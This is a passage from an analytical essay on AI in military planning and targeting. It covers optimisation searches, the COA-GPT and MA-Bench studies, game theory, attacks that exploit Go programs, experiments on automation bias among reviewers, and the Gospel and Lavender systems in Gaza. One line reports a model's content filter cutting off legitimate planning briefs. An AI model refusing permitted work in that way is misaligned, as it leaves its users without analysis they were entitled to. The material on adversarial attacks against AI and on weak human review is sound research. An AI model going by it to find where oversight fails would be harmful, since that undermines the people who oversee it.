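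The program started with 256 placements chosen to be as varied as possible. It then made new ones by moving one platoon in a good placement, usually to somewhere nearby, or by combining two good placements. It simulated each new one and discarded the worst, so the set of 256 gradually improved. With ten platoons, it found its answer in under eight minutes, after trying about 4,500 placements. The simulated fights used US Army tables that give each side's losses for a given strength ratio and type of attack and defence.

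In this simulation, seven platoons were enough to stop the 16 attackers. The best plan used one infantry platoon to delay the enemy, kept five platoons together further back for the main battle and placed a tank platoon in a third area. But the attackers kept to fixed routes whatever happened, and the simulation ignored terrain and weather. A defender who knows every road the enemy will take can concentrate in the right place, so seven platoons would probably not be enough in a real battle. The study shows that a search can find good placements within a set of rules. Schubert and colleagues did not ask officers to solve the same problem, so the study does not show whether the search finds better placements than a battalion staff would.

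The scoring rule gives most weight to stopping the enemy from breaking through, then to limiting the defenders' own losses, and a commander might well dispute how it balances the two. With the researchers' chosen weights, letting through one unit of enemy strength is as bad as losing 5.5 units of the defenders' own. The program would therefore sacrifice five platoons to stop one enemy platoon of equal strength. That could be right if the enemy platoon was about to capture the only port, but it would be a terrible decision on the first day of a long war.

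Schubert and colleagues' program groups similar plans and shows the commander the best of each group, because an officer given only the top plan can only accept or reject it. With seven platoons it found 51 groups, only two of which contained a winning plan. A commander can see from this that the defence has little room for error, which the top plan alone would not show.

Goecks and Waytowich at the US Army Research Laboratory built COA-GPT, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to plan an attack on a modified map from the computer game StarCraft II. Sixteen units had to cross a river by several bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. The model gave each unit one order at the start, and the unit followed it to the end. The best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4 per cent less on average than a human expert.

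This was a good result for 2024, because the expert could change orders throughout the game and the model could not. However, humans had advised the best version twice, telling it to send its aircraft against the enemy's aircraft and to split the main force between two artillery units. The enemy was also a simple script that mostly waited in fixed positions. COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the expert did, and the score hid some of these losses because it added 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed and subtracted 10 for each friendly unit lost. Losing ten units to destroy ten therefore left the score unchanged, though few commanders would consider that a neutral outcome.

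### Language models as staff officers

An army is more likely to start by giving its officers a language model as an assistant than by letting the model plan alone. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. The players used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o.

In a Pacific war game, a team asked Donovan for a plan early on. The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits. The players realised this half an hour into the game, but one of them still deferred to the plan, saying "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost because of the delay.

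In the other exercise, students had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Donovan did not suggest Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as proof that a machine cannot reason by abduction, but the students never considered Taiwan either. The students also did not simply follow the machine, since their final policy was far less aggressive than its first recommendation.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and it concerns a model that newer ones have long surpassed. The two exercises show that an assistant can fail a staff by proposing something that won't work or by leaving out something the staff needed to hear. Finding out how often teams defer to a machine would take controlled studies.

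Newer models still leave a lot out. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026) tested 20 models on mission analysis, the step in which a staff works out what the problem is before anyone proposes a plan. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents such as orders, intelligence reports and legal annexes. They also wrote 1,257 requirements for the resulting briefs, some for points a brief had to include and others for specific mistakes it had to avoid. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62 per cent of them. The table gives averages across the models.

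| What the brief had to contain | Share the models got right |
|---|---|
| Facts stated in one document | 58% |
| Conclusions drawn from several documents | 49% |
| Judgements that no document states | 33% |
| Limits on what the force must or may not do | 72% |
| Decision points and places to watch | 38% |
| Information the commander still needs | 31% |

The models were much better at describing a situation than at anticipating the decisions it would require. In one scenario, the United States protects Cuban civilians while secretly planning to overthrow the government. A good brief has to keep the two efforts separate, because confusing them would let Cuba's allies portray the protection as an invasion. Claude Opus 5's brief had a smaller fault that is typical of the rest. The documents named seven partner governments, but the brief referred only to "willing regional partners". An officer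 would see nothing wrong with that phrase but could not plan with it.

About 60 per cent of the missing points were omissions, and only 1.6 per cent were wrong or unsupported statements. Omissions are hard to catch because a reviewer has to know what ought to be there. The briefs also contained about four specific mistakes each, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Giving the models more time to reason did not consistently help. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off every brief on one crisis and most of those on another, so a headquarters that relied on the model would have had no complete analysis of the first.

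These scores don't show that people do better. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written briefs for comparison, partly because a planning team needs a week or more to write one. Human staffs also overlook things, as the students who forgot Taiwan did. Another language model graded the briefs, and experts don't fully agree on how to grade them. When four trained planners checked 190 verdicts of the same kind, they split two against two on 26. The models also had to stay within 3,000 words, and some scored noticeably better without that limit. Scale AI, which sells Donovan, ran the study. Low scores for ordinary models don't make the industry look good, but they could help to sell more elaborate systems.

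There is some evidence that elaborate systems plan better. In *IFPV*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had several AI agents plan a simulated strike by bombers and fighters against air defences. One agent proposed routes, another estimated the success, losses and time for each, and a third wrote the plan. A program then checked ranges, ammunition and timing against fixed rules and returned faulty plans for repair. The resulting plans destroyed the target in 61 per cent of simulated attacks, compared with 49 per cent for plans written by Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. Huang and colleagues did not test human planners, and their simulation has no ground manoeuvre. But a similar check on resources would have rejected the faulty Donovan plan before the team saw it.

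The same experiment shows how much a plan's score depends on the simulated enemy. When the language model GLM-5 controlled the defences in the easier setting, plans by another model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, succeeded 67 per cent of the time. Against an enemy that Huang and colleagues had trained to predict the bombers' movements, they succeeded 4 per cent of the time. The 67 per cent may rest on as few as three attacks, since all the averages published with it are whole numbers or thirds. Even so, if the true rate were 5 per cent, there would be less than a 1 per cent chance of two or more successes in three attacks. A staff that had tested the plans only against GLM-5 would have gone into battle far too confident in them.

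## What an adapting enemy does to the calculation

The bombing plans that succeeded only 4 per cent of the time were used against an enemy that had learned to predict where the bombers would go. Real enemies learn too. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, shows that battle against a thinking opponent can still be partly calculated, although officers often conclude that it can't be.

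### Two roads to a town

Suppose an attacker can reach a town by road A or road B, and the defender has only enough troops to guard one. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the attack's chance of success.

| | Defender guards A | Defender guards B |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack on A** | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| **Attack on B** | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Road A is the better road, but an attacker who always takes it will find it guarded and succeed only 20 per cent of the time. The attacker therefore has to choose unpredictably, taking A with probability p. If the defender guards A, the attack's chance of success is 0.2p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. If the defender guards B, it is p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.8p. The attacker's worst-case chance is highest when these are equal, at p = 0.6/1.4, or about 43 per cent. The attack then succeeds about 54 per cent of the time, whichever road the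 defender guards. By the same reasoning, the defender should guard A about 57 per cent of the time, which limits the attacker to about 54 per cent on either road.

The attacker takes the better road less than half the time because the defender guards it more often. Even a cleverer attacker could do no better if the defender announced the 57 per cent in advance, as long as tonight's choice stayed secret. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player game has such a solution if the options are finite and one side's gain is the other's loss. War only roughly meets the last condition, since both armies may want to avoid a long siege.

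The difficulty begins when the enemy adds an option that is not in the model. Suppose the attacker discovers that tanks can use a forest track, where an attack has a 70 per cent chance of success if the track is unguarded and 20 per cent if it is guarded. A defender who doesn't know about the track keeps dividing the guard between A and B, so the attacker succeeds 70 per cent of the time. Once the defender finds out, the best policy is to guard A 49 per cent of the time, B 32 per cent and the track 19 per cent, which lowers the attacker's chance to 61 per cent and removes more than half of what the attacker gained from the track.

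A careful defender might prepare for a route nobody has thought of by keeping the guard in reserve where all the approaches meet. Suppose an attack by any route then has a 0.6 chance of succeeding. A program whose map shows two roads will reject this plan, because 0.6 is worse for the defender than 0.54. But the reserve is the better choice if there is more than about a 36 per cent chance that the attacker has a third route like the track. The calculation is easy given that chance, but there are no records from which to estimate it.

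### Machines that bluff

People who doubted that machines could cope with a devious opponent used to point to games with hidden information. Poker was the earliest of these games in which programs beat top professionals, first at the two-player game and then, with Pluribus, at a table of several players. In Texas hold'em, however, an opponent can hold only 1,326 hands. Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and must guess which enemy piece is which, allows more than 10³³ arrangements. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, a program that reached the top three on an internet platform but was not superhuman.

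A far cheaper program, Ataraxos, got a better result in 2025. It cost a few thousand dollars to train and learned by playing against itself (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, 2025). A separate network learned from those games to guess the enemy's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos draws many plausible arrangements from this network, plays its candidate moves out against them and shifts towards the moves that do well. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. Niemeijer had three weeks for the match and knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he was free to look for a weakness he could exploit, but he didn't find one that worked.

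Generals.io is closer to a battle. Two players move armies at the same time across a map, most of which they can't see, and they can feint on one flank or slip around the enemy unseen. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that trained for a week on four graphics processors, without any human games to copy, and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. So bluff and hidden information are no longer good reasons to think that machines can't fight.

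### The weakness in Go programs

The result from Go is less reassuring, even though both players can see the whole board. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. These programs won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet they lost to amateurs. They beat KataGo by creating positions with large rings of stones, which it misjudged, and human experts could learn to beat it the same way.

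KataGo's developer then added positions of this kind to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that the retrained program no longer lost to the original attacker, but that the attacker won 92 per cent of games after further training of its own. The researchers also ran nine rounds in which an attacker was trained to find a weakness and KataGo was then trained to defend against it. The final defender could beat nearly every attacker from earlier rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the defender, still won 81 per cent of games, though it did worse when the defender searched further ahead. A third defence, which used a different type of network, also failed.

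Researchers have made some progress since. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues cut the known attack's chance of success from 70 to 24 per cent by mixing two types of network. But they measured this on 24 games that Wang's team had provided, and the earlier defences had also stopped known attacks before failing against new ones. KataGo has since moved to a new design, which misreads complicated fights less often, according to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. The attack studies are older than that design, so they can't show whether it has the same weakness.

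People have also learned to do better against KataGo by ordinary play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 after months of study. He had a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points, though some analysts had thought he might need as many as six stones. In the second game KataGo chose a long standard opening. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that Shin followed it for over 50 moves without a mistake, which settled a quarter of the board and left less room for complications. An army with an advantage can likewise try to keep the battle simple.

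Shin remarked that KataGo takes no desperate risks even when it is behind. The safe strategy in the two-road game has a similar drawback. If a lazy defender guards B every night, an attacker who always takes A will always succeed, but one who keeps to the safe strategy of taking A 43 per cent of the time will succeed only 54 per cent of the time. However, an attacker who always takes A becomes predictable, which is dangerous if the defender is only pretending to be lazy.

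### What land war lacks

Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which someone can build "fast, accurate simulators". The game Generals.io illustrates how strict that condition is. When 30 units attack 20, exactly 10 are left. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 real games in their simulator, and it matched every square on every turn. By contrast, even the best single fit of Lanchester's equations left more than a third of the variation in losses at Kursk unexplained.

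The rules of a game also stay fixed. A Stratego player can hide which piece is the marshal but can't add a forty-first piece or invent a new kind. When two pieces fight, both players see what they were, so the fight exposes any bluff about them. In war, an army may bomb a dummy tank, count it as a real one and learn the wrong lesson.

The Generals.io simulator can also run more than seven months of normal play in one second, whereas a battle for a particular town happens once. And a game has a clear score. Straka's program received 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but a brigade that holds a town and loses half its soldiers may have won or lost, depending on what the campaign needs next.

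Dumitru Minzarari, a former Moldovan officer and defence official, thinks simulation can make up for the missing battles. In War on the Rocks' *From Deception to Attrition*, he recalls a classic training story in which a lieutenant defends a river crossing in six successive dreams and learns from each defeat. An AI could do this millions of times. Minzarari also argues that exposure, the extent to which the enemy can locate and reach a unit, matters most in combat. He calculates that 30 soldiers can destroy 100 if they stay hidden well enough to eliminate more than about 3.3 enemies for each soldier they lose. A program that explored enough simulated battles would find ways to do this that people overlook.

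That is plausible if the simulation contains the right possibilities. A program could find the forest track before the enemy does if its simulation includes the slope of the ground, the width between the trees and the weight of a tank, but not if it has only a road map, however many battles it simulates. Millions of simulated battles also help only if the enemy in them behaves like the real one, and a simulated enemy can hide only in ways that the simulation allows.

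### Camouflage and the training set

In the Vietnam-era sensor campaign in Laos that Barrett-Taylor and Wilde describe, the computers did not detect supply trucks directly. They received signals that usually meant trucks, and the North Vietnamese could fool the sensors by breaking the link between signal and truck, without understanding the computers. The campaign is weaker evidence about present software, which can compare several kinds of sensor and learn from its errors.

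Camouflage still works against newer systems. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that makes partly autonomous drones for the front, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. This is one developer's estimate, and it includes no comparison with human operators, whom camouflage also fools, but he has little commercial reason to understate what such systems can do. He also says that automatic targeting works well in massive offensives, where targets are in the open. Moving troops are the hardest to hide, so the same software may do much better against an attack than against soldiers who have dug in.

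A program may also give no sign that it has met something unfamiliar. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting tool was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, while reporting 90 per cent confidence. The general who described the tool said it had been trained on the wrong data, so it failed without an enemy adapting to it.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect enemies to cause such failures on purpose. If AI becomes good at solving a problem, they write, "a savvy adversary will attempt to change the problem". The enemy might use tactics that are hard to detect, pursue unexpected aims or corrupt the data from which the machine learns. They say such an enemy goes "beyond the training set", meaning the examples used to train the program.

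But adapting also limits what the enemy can do. A battalion that hides all day and moves only at night delivers fewer supplies and attacks less often, so software that forces it to do this is useful even if the software finds few targets. Human staffs face the same kind of enemy, so Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument counts against machines only if people adapt better.

### Who adapts faster?

Machines might adapt faster than soldiers, since a program can retrain overnight and update every drone, while an army may need months to retrain its soldiers. How much this helps depends on the slowest step. Suppose a program finds 80 per cent of targets when it is up to date and 30 per cent after the enemy changes its camouflage, which happens every 28 days. Noticing the change and collecting enough new pictures takes 13 days, and retraining takes one more, so the program finds 55 per cent of targets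 on average. Instant retraining would raise this only to about 57 per cent, but halving the whole delay to 7 days would raise it to 67.5 per cent. Much of that delay depends on people noticing and reporting that something is wrong.

In Go the attacker had the advantage, and its training took a small fraction of the computing used to train the defender. But the attacker had unlimited access to a copy of KataGo's network. An enemy army would rarely have such access unless it captured or stole the software, and Niemeijer, with only 20 games, could not beat Ataraxos in this way. Secrecy is still not a complete defence. Wang and colleagues' attack also worked on Go programs that their attacker had never trained against, and in a long war an enemy can repeatedly observe what a system hits and misses.

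Retraining a program cannot counter some of the changes an enemy makes. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect an enemy who faces accurate targeting to present targets that are more morally troubling to attack, spread disinformation and exploit divisions within an alliance. They think wars between armies with AI could therefore drag on without a clear result. A program that learned to see through every new kind of camouflage would not help much against an enemy who had stopped trying to win the battle and was waiting for the other side's voters to tire of the war.

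## Whether the person who approves a machine's recommendation is really judging it

Three of the four positions rely at some point on a person to check what a machine proposes. Advocates of machine command such as Hinote keep a human veto over targets, Goldfarb and Lindsay leave judgement to people, and many who want humans to make lethal decisions ask that a person approve each strike. These safeguards achieve little if the person approves everything. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said reviewers often lack the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation.

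Reviewers can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents with the American Patriot air-defence system that killed three people in 2003, partly because the system's automatic identification failed and partly because its users were used to relying on the automatic settings. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's output despite good evidence that it is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress.

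### Telling the two apart

To detect either bias, experimenters ask people to answer alone, then show them advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong and count how many change their answers. Counting how often people agree with a machine is not enough, because agreeing is correct when the machine is right.

| | Person switches to the advice | Person keeps a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is correct** | Good use of the machine | Algorithm aversion |
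| **Advice is wrong** | Automation bias | Sound rejection |

This method detects errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, but not errors of omission, in which they overlook a threat because no alarm sounded.

In a study published in a journal in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn used the method on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds, each with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in training.

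People switched 23 per cent of the time. They switched more when the task was harder or the adviser well tested, and less if they had done well when practising. The predicted chance of switching on an AI's advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25 per cent for those with a little more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to beginners' overconfidence. But their measure treats switches to correct and wrong advice alike, so it shows how much people relied on the AI but not whether that reliance was mistaken.

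### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, out of 529 invited. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier 2022 experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured bias only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could check the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide.

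| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Predicted chance of following wrong advice when it came | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The predictions in the third row allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. Cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The margins of error are still wide, running from 4 to 12 per cent for cadets and from 15 to 21 per cent for the public.

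The comparison is harder to interpret because the public scored 52 per cent in practice, about what guessing between two answers would produce. Someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to an answer when an adviser disagrees, so some of the public's "bias" may have been a sensible response to not knowing. Allowing for practice scores did not remove the gap, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

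The similar figures for rejecting correct advice are weaker evidence. The 702 members of the public each had five easier rounds, about 45 per cent of them with AI advice, so they received advice in about 1,580 rounds. Kahn and colleagues count 1,592, so they seem to have included rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct answer that matched the advice would then count as averse to algorithms. The true rate of aversion is probably lower than reported, and it may differ between the groups.

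Training is a plausible reason for the cadets' better results. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they scored much higher than the public on knowledge of it. They were also more enthusiastic about its benefits and more worried about its dangers. They switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described an adviser as extensively tested, but the description barely changed how often the public switched.

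However, once the analysis accounted for which group people belonged to, neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes to it predicted who would follow wrong advice. The cadets also differed from the public in nationality, motivation and the selection that had led them to a military academy, and they took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference. An academy could test this by comparing cadets before and after a course on AI with others who had not yet taken it.

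### When the reviewer can't check

People did much worse in an experiment where they had nothing to check the advice against. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed 135 people eight pictures in rapid succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared unmarked, and participants had to remember which of the two it contained before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile. After they answered, a robot gave an opinion that, unknown to them, was random. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72 per cent of rounds, but their accuracy was only 54 per cent after the robot disagreed.

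They were wrong to trust this robot, but trusting a better one could be sensible. Suppose a reviewer is right 72 per cent of the time and a program 90 per cent, and their errors are independent. Only the reviewer is right in 7.2 per cent of cases (0.72 × 0.1), and only the program is right in 25.2 per cent (0.28 × 0.9). When they disagree, the reviewer is right just 22 per cent of the time and should usually give way. If the program is guessing, the reviewer is right in 72 per cent of disagreements and should stick to their own judgement. A reviewer who doesn't know the program's error rate can't tell whether to give way, and that rate may change as soon as the enemy changes its camouflage.

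Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted 60 to 80 per cent of automated recommendations even when these were demonstrably wrong. Cadets who could consult a guide accepted wrong recommendations about 8 per cent of the time. The rate varies between groups of reviewers, and may depend more on whether they can check the answer themselves than on whether they are soldiers.

### Experiments with serving personnel

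The largest recent military experiment found the opposite of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Features that explained the recommendation reduced the aversion. The researchers call for caution in an account for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) because this is a single study with clear limitations.

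The result counts against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to machines. It doesn't show that they review recommendations well, since an officer who distrusts every one will also reject the sound ones. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, which appears to be the plan for the same project, describes an experimental survey with simulated decisions. People may be more careful in a survey than at the end of a long shift with hundreds of targets waiting.

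Surveys of attitudes are even less direct evidence of how people review a machine's recommendations. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to rate their trust in imaginary military AI systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.68 for systems that shared control with people and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. It fell to 0.47 for systems that would put the most civilians at risk. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey doesn't reproduce the stresses of a crisis, such as anxiety and lack of sleep. The survey also shows only what officers want from a machine, not whether they would notice its mistakes.

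Advice can also change what people consider acceptable. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work for three months with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser in a simulated command post. The cadets then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 cadets changed their answer. The robot and the human were equally persuasive. When the same adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed again.

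The cadets' judgement shifted with the advice, which is a problem for the idea of leaving prediction to machines and judgement to people. But every cadet received advice, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have changed their answers simply because they were asked again. Some may also have guessed what the researchers expected. The human adviser had equal influence, which suggests that the problem is older than machine advice, since a persuasive chief of staff can also sway a general.

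The short time limits in the aircraft task create some pressure, but the survey took the cadets only about 12 minutes and no lives were at stake. A player in the Army War College exercise who deferred to a faulty plan was at least working in a team under time pressure, but one anecdote can't show how often this happens. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army's procedures could also cause excessive trust. If standing orders tell reviewers to accept the software's output unless they can disprove it, even reviewers with no automation bias will approve too much.

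### How much time each target gets

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets a day, and 20 reviewers share them, each working 12 hours. Together they have 14,400 minutes, or about 14 minutes for each target. With 10,000 targets a day, they would have less than a minute and a half for each. These numbers are illustrative, and they overstate the time available, since nobody can review for 12 hours without a break. Reviews in Gaza reportedly lasted only seconds, which would mean even less checking, though Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong.

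The number of wrong approvals can grow faster than the number of proposed targets. Suppose 5 per cent of proposals are wrong, and a 14-minute review catches 80 per cent of these errors while a hurried one catches 20 per cent. Reviewers who have 14 minutes for each of 1,000 proposals approve 10 of the 50 wrong ones. If they have to hurry through 10,000, they approve 400 of the 500 wrong ones, 40 times as many. The headquarters would need 200 reviewers to keep giving each proposal 14 minutes.

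Reviewers could instead divide their time unevenly. If they spent 30 seconds on each of 9,000 clear cases, they would have almost ten minutes for each of the 1,000 doubtful ones. But the cases have to be sorted first, and if the program sorts them by its own confidence, reviewers will spend only 30 seconds on each of its confident mistakes. The Air Force's experimental targeting tool was overconfident, so it would have put most of its errors among the clear cases.

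Improving the program may also make its reviewers less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. Even so, a better program can reduce the number of errors that get through. If a program is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the reviewer catches 60 per cent of its errors, 4 errors per 100 targets get through. If a better program is wrong 2 per cent of the time and a complacent reviewer catches only 20 per cent of its errors, 1.6 get through. But if the enemy finds a way to deceive the better program, raising its error rate to 20 per cent, and the reviewer remains as complacent, 16 get through.

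### What a reviewer can and can't catch

A reviewer can catch a recommendation that conflicts with something they know or can look up. The program may recommend striking a bridge that the brigade needs tomorrow, a vehicle that another unit destroyed yesterday, or a building that is now a clinic. This is a good reason to give reviewers sources of information that the program doesn't use, such as a call to the patrol nearest the target.

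A reviewer can't catch an error in data that both they and the program rely on. Suppose 3 of every 100 buildings in a database of enemy barracks now house families. A reviewer who checks each target against the database will approve all three, however careful they are and however long they take, and so will a second reviewer using the same database. More time helps only if the reviewer uses it to get new information, such as a recent photograph. Somebody on the staff also has to keep the database up to date.

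Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing that in a system based on statistical inference, a small change in the input can produce a very different output, and that it may be hard to work out afterwards why the system recommended a target. A reviewer who knows how an older program fails may therefore not know what to look for in a newer one.

### Remedies

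A common proposal is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the machine's. People in all the switching experiments did this, with very different results. Answering first may have helped the cadets keep their correct answers, but Holbrook's participants did the same and still usually gave way. None of these experiments compared people who answered first with people who saw the advice first, so they don't show how much the rule helps. The rule also removes most of the machine's expected time savings. An army could apply it to a random tenth of targets, or to every target where civilians are likely to be present.

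The evidence for showing the machine's uncertainty or its reasons is more direct, but mixed. The Israeli personnel evaluated recommendations more thoughtfully when they came with explanations. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites an analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when following the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided. A photograph of a target with the suspected launcher circled might meet this condition, while a list of 200 weighted factors would not. Information about reliability also has to be true. The cadets paid attention to whether an adviser was described as well tested, but in the experiment this description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

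Designers can also choose whether the software gives an answer or helps the reviewer work one out. In Spatola's experiments, people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and later missed even obvious errors. A targeting program could lay out the evidence for and against a strike and leave the conclusion to the reviewer, though this would be slower.

Seeding errors means mixing false recommendations in with the real ones to see whether reviewers catch them. Airports do something similar by inserting images of weapons into baggage scans. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 seeded errors, the staff can estimate that reviewers catch about 60 per cent of errors of that kind. If reviewers also caught 30 real errors, there were probably about 50 in total, and about 20 got through. Lyell and Coiera's finding indirectly supports seeding, because seeded errors make a system seem less consistently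 accurate. But the staff can seed only mistakes they have thought of, and they must ensure that no seeded target reaches a weapon.

Rotating reviewers between tasks might prevent boredom and fatigue, but none of these experiments tested it. A unit could easily do so by planting errors and comparing how many its reviewers catch in the first and last hours of a shift.

Reviewers also need to learn which of their decisions were wrong. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) proposes reports after each operation on where AI worked or failed, and independent boards to investigate failures. The United States has recently moved in the other direction. According to Military Times, the Pentagon's inspector general reported in May that the department had lost or reassigned staff who work on civilian harm, and that funding for a platform to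 manage data about it had ended. Without such records, a reviewer who approves a wrong target may never find out, and the army can't measure how good its reviewers are.

### Losing the skill to disagree

Today's reviewers mostly learned to identify targets and plan attacks without much help from AI. Their successors may learn mainly by approving a program's suggestions. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat fear harm to commanders' intuition. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre discusses another risk, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls "moral deskilling". Soldiers may gradually lose the ability to make ethical decisions under pressure if software makes those decisions for them.

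A loss of skill would also weaken human review as a safeguard. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who had identified all five practice aircraft correctly were about five percentage points less likely to change their answer on an AI's advice than those who had identified none. An officer who has never planned a river crossing by hand may not see that a program has allowed too little time for it.

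There is little evidence that commanders lose skill in this way. Spatola's participants became worse at noticing errors while they had help, which is a loss of vigilance. To show a loss of skill, researchers would have to take the software away after some months and compare officers who had used it with officers who hadn't. None of these experiments did so. Some loss of skill may also be harmless, because few officers need to work out march times by hand if several computers can do it.

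A headquarters could protect the skills it needs by working without the software on, say, one shift in ten. This would slow the work somewhat, but the staff would still be able to carry on if the enemy jammed or corrupted the system. It would also show how often the staff and the program reach different answers when working independently.

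## How algorithmic targeting has worked in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Armies have used targeting software on real targets in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, whereas most experiments on human reviewers use volunteers and invented targets. These wars provide far more cases than any experiment, but the evidence is worse because each army controls its own records and the insiders who talk about the software usually do so anonymously.

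### The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli army has publicised a system called the Gospel, which it uses to recommend buildings and other structures to bomb. Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the army until January 2023, told an interviewer that analysts used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas in the fighting of 2021 a machine produced 100 a day, half of which the army attacked. The army has described its aim as a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. A headquarters could not tell from a complete match alone whether the machine had become very good or its analysts had stopped checking.

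Lavender deals with people, and most public knowledge of it comes from *'Lavender'*, an investigation in +972 Magazine for which the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the program learned the characteristics of known militants, such as changing phones often, and then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. Officers checked a sample of several hundred and found that about 90 per cent were correct. The army then let staff act on the list without examining the data behind each name. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. Other software alerted the army when a marked man had gone home, where his family would be too. The officers said that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior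 militant.

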